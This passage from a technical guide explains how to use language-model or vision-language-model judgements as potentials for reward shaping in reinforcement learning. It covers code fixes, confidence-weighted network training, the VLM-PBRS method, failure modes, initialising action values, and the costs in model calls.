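If a switch is unavoidable, the experimenter could estimate the shift on a fixed set of descriptions and subtract it. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays and reduced a shift of 133 points out of 1,000 to almost nothing on average. The correction still had a typical error of 6.6 points, or 0.0066 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than the limit of 0.005 suggested for the key-and-door world. It is safer to discard the stored scores and switch between episodes, so that no visit mixes two versions.

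### Correcting the code

The missing discount factor is the easiest fault to correct. If the shaping reward and the agent's updates take γ from a single setting, they will still use the same value after someone changes it.

Fixing the subgoal error in the algorithm by Hounwanou and colleagues requires reordering its steps. After each move, the program should check whether the subgoal is complete, do any replanning, and only then score the new state against the current subgoal. It should use that same score for both the move into the state and the move out of it.

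The corrected program has an awkward side effect. In the earlier example, picking up the key now lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4, for a shaping reward of −0.104, because the agent has only just started on its next subgoal. The sums cancel, but the agent loses reward just as it makes progress. Counting completed subgoals in the potential solves this:

Φ = (subgoals completed + score for the current subgoal) / total subgoals.

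With three subgoals, picking up the key raises the potential from 0.5/3 = 0.167 to 1.4/3 = 0.467 and gives a shaping reward of +0.295. Useless subgoals in the plan also raise the potential, but the agent can't keep that reward because the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode.

Setting the final potential to zero can also make finishing look like a loss until the agent has learned better estimates. This happens when the potential of the state before the last step exceeds the reward for the goal, because the last step subtracts that whole potential. Keeping the potential below the goal reward prevents the problem.

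### Training a network on the model's judgements

An experimenter can train a small network on the language model's answers and use the network's output as the potential, instead of putting the answers straight into the shaping formula. Lin and colleagues did this in 2024. The models they used are now far out of date, but the reasoning behind their method still applies.

From a language model's comparisons of consecutive states, their network learns a score Φ for each state. The scores imply a probability p that state b ranks above state a:

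p = 1 / (1 + e^−(Φ(b) − Φ(a))).

Suppose the language model answers the same question several times and prefers b in a share c of its answers. Lin and colleagues call this share the model's confidence, and they show that ordinary training on all the answers is the same as minimizing a *confidence-weighted loss*:

−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p).

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when p = c, which means that

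Φ(b) − Φ(a) = log(c / (1 − c)).

If the model prefers b nine times out of ten, the scores are 2.20 apart. At six times out of ten, the difference is 0.41, and at five out of ten it is zero. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two states converge as their rankings become more inconsistent. An unsure model therefore produces a shaping reward near zero instead of a misleading one.

In a world with two locked doors, one network was trained on rankings that were perfectly consistent except in one area, where the answers were split evenly. Its scores became flat in that area and kept the correct slope elsewhere.

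The theorem concerns consistency, not accuracy. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the network learns a large difference in the wrong direction. The potential remains valid, but it guides the agent badly.

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs from each of three grid worlds. The first figure in each table cell gives the accuracy of the language model's own rankings, and the second gives the accuracy of the network trained on them.

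| Model | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% → 77% | 54% → 55% | 58% → 66% |
| Mixtral | 76% → 89% | 65% → 74% | 60% → 66% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% → 98% | 89% → 97% | 90% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 100% → 100% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 99% |

The network was usually more accurate than its training labels, probably because it had to fit thousands of rankings with one number per state, so correct answers about similar pairs outweighed isolated errors. Even so, with only one answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no agent learned to solve either world with locked doors.

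Lin and colleagues then tested whether repeating each question would help. They took correct rankings for the world with two locked doors and reversed some of them at random. With 60% of the answers correct, ten answers per pair raised the average return from zero to nearly the optimum.

The ten answers alone can't explain this. At 60% accuracy, a majority of ten is right for 63% of pairs, wrong for 17% and tied for 20%. The rest presumably came from the network combining evidence from many pairs.

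The test is also easier than real use, because its errors were designed to be independent. A language model that misreads a map may make the same mistake all ten times it is asked. With real answers from Mixtral, using five answers per pair instead of one gave faster learning and higher returns in all four environments tested, but these didn't include the world with two locked doors.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025) extended the method to teams by having the model rank states from each agent's point of view. Both versions leave γ out of the reward, but this doesn't affect the network's training, so anyone with a task reward can use the same network in the correct formula, which includes γ.

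### VLM-PBRS: learning a potential from images

VLM-PBRS (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses the correct formula. Its agent first explores for 10,000 steps without guidance. Then, every 4,000 steps, a vision-language model compares 20 random pairs of images collected so far. The program continues training the network on all the answers, then recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer.

The potential is zero in terminal states. In all other states it is 0.9 times the network's output, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so the shaped reward for finishing is always at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

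Müller and Kudenko compared this with training on the task's reward alone, using seven robot tasks and five runs per method. The labels were only 48% to 75% accurate, while always choosing the same position would score 49.5%.

VLM-PBRS still learned faster in all seven tasks, though only slightly in the two where the labels were no better than chance. In the button-pressing task, labels that were 59% accurate led to faster learning than a hand-designed reward that used information hidden from the agent. Learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen tasks, even though their labels were 60% to 75% accurate. Müller and Kudenko attribute this to the more complex states and actions.

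In the test with deliberately wrong answers, accuracy below 50% slowed early learning, and clear gains began at 60%. Five labels per round gave the worst results, but 10, 20 and 40 worked about equally well.

The vision-language model is strongly biased toward the second image, but this only weakens the guidance. Because the image order is random, similar pairs get contradictory labels, which pull the two images' scores together, as in Lin and colleagues' theorem.

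### What can go wrong with a network

A network whose weights no longer change is a fixed formula. The same input gives the same output, apart from rounding, so it passes the re-scoring check by construction. It can't produce cyclic preferences either. But other faults remain possible:

- **The program retrains the network between arrival and departure.** If the state's score moves from 0.5 to 0.6 in that time, the agent loses 0.1. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so retraining can also shift all of them at once. Retraining only between episodes or reusing the arrival score avoids the mismatch.
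- **The network is in the wrong mode.** Some networks, including the ResNet-18 design used for the kitchen tasks, behave differently during their own training, when the score of one image depends on the others processed with it. The program must switch this off before computing shaping rewards.
- **The input changes while the state stays the same.** A network that reads text can be sensitive to wording, and one that reads images can be sensitive to lighting or camera position.
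- **The agent reaches unfamiliar states.** Lin and colleagues trained their network once, on randomly sampled states, so its scores may be poor in places that only a skilled agent reaches. Müller and Kudenko keep adding images from the agent's own experience, but they warn that frequent changes to the rewards may slow learning.

In Müller and Kudenko's system, the first fault should be rare. Episodes in four of the tasks last 500 steps, so retraining every 4,000 steps falls between episodes. Kitchen episodes last 280 steps, so retraining can fall in the middle of one. Recomputing the buffer corrects the resulting error if it replaces both scores for every stored move, but a learner without a buffer would keep the error.

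### Using the scores as initial estimates

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial estimates suggests dropping shaping rewards entirely. The program can have the model score each state once, use that score as the learner's initial estimate (its *action value*) for every action in that state, and then train the learner on the task's reward alone.

To see why this has the same effect as shaping, compare two agents that experience the same moves. The first gets shaping rewards and starts with values Q of zero. After each move, it changes its value for action a in state s in proportion to

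r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second gets no shaping rewards, and its values start at Φ(s). Its values are therefore Q + Φ, and it changes them in proportion to

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal, so the agents' values always differ by Φ(s). Since that difference is the same for every action in a state, both agents choose actions in the same way under any rule that depends only on differences between action values. Wiewiora notes that almost all the rules in use are of this kind.

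If the language model's scores are used only to set the agent's initial values, there is no second score that could differ from the first, and the agent can't collect extra reward by repeating a loop. Wiewiora recommends this method for any environment with separate, countable states.

The initial values still matter. Wiewiora points out that an agent whose initial values are too low may take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time. Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that initial values also affect agents that get shaping rewards. On a 25 × 25 grid with an ideal potential, agents whose values started at 0 learned quickly, but those starting at −1 or 1 didn't settle on a good policy within 100,000 steps.

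Neural networks are the main obstacle to using the scores as initial values. They have no separate entry for each state, so the experimenter would first have to train the network to reproduce the scores, and later updates for one state could overwrite the values of others before the agent reached them. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for such learners, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the equivalence's conditions unrealistically strict. Initial values also cannot reproduce a potential that changes during training.

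Adding Φ(s) to the network's output as a separate term doesn't get around this. The network then has to learn the first agent's values, and every update again includes the shaping reward, computed from Φ(s′) and Φ(s). The program therefore again needs the same score for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves.

Two systems put a language model's estimates into the action values during training. *Enhancing Q-Learning with Large Language Model Heuristics* (2024) reports that agents recover from wrong estimates within a finite number of steps, and *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) makes a similar claim about the policy they finally learn. This is plausible if the program eventually stops inserting estimates and the agent keeps exploring, because the task's own rewards then determine what the agent finally learns. *Q-Shaping* also reports much better final performance than two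 systems in which a language model writes the reward function. Neither of those uses potential-based shaping, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two safer methods, potential-based shaping or inserting estimates into the action values, is better.

### What the options cost

The table compares the number of model calls in a training run of one million steps.

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
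| Two new scores per move | 2,000,000 |
| One score per visit | about 1,000,000 |
| One score per visit, averaged over 21 calls | about 21,000,000 |
| Scores stored by exact text | one per distinct text |
| Scores as initial action values | one per distinct state |
| VLM-PBRS | about 5,000 |

Storing scores helps most in small worlds. A key-and-door world with 16 squares has at most 64 states to score if the key is either in its original place or in the agent's hand, and the door is either locked or open. In a robot task, the same state hardly ever recurs exactly, so stored scores would almost never be reused.

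Lin and colleagues used 6,000 comparisons for training runs of about 700,000 steps in the world with two locked doors. Collecting ten answers per pair would take 60,000 calls, still less than a tenth of the number needed to score every visit. However, a comparison can require a longer response than a score, which can be a single number. In VLM-PBRS, for example, the model has to describe both images before answering.

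Running time was the deciding factor for Hounwanou and colleagues. Their model ran on an ordinary processor and took about 52 seconds per call, mostly for writing plans. At that speed, a run of 30,000 steps would take 36 days with two calls per step and 18 days with one. A budget of 5,000 comparisons would take three days. Single-number replies would be quicker than plans, but the ratios between these times would be similar.

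A frozen network also lets the experimenter test thousands of loops, because walking them requires no calls to the language model.

### The order of work

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost nothing, and to make any repair that changes the scores before measuring those scores.

1. **Test the code with a lookup table.** Run the open-path test on complete episodes, including ones with a change of subgoal and each kind of ending. Correct the code until only rounding errors remain.
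2. **Fix the inputs.** Introduce once-per-visit scoring, a single template and a pinned model version. These repairs add no calls, and measurements made before them would soon be out of date.
3. **Re-score a sample of states.** Compare the noise with the usual change in score from one step to the next. If the noise is too large, average several calls, store the results or train a network.
4. **Test different wordings.** Use every form of description that the program can still produce. If the template leaves only one per state, this check can wait until someone wants to change it.
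5. **Walk loops with the real scorer.** This matters most if the model sees two states at once or reads the agent's history.
6. **Repeat the checks that a repair could affect.** A new template can change the noise, and retraining a network changes every score. Use new states, because the repair may work only on those that revealed the fault.
7. **Start training, with an unshaped control run.** Log the deviation from the expected return gap in every episode, and re-score a fixed set of descriptions at regular intervals if the program still makes live calls.

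If a discrepancy is still above the tolerance after all these steps, the experimenter can multiply the potential by a smaller constant. If the guidance then becomes too weak to speed up learning, training without shaping is better.
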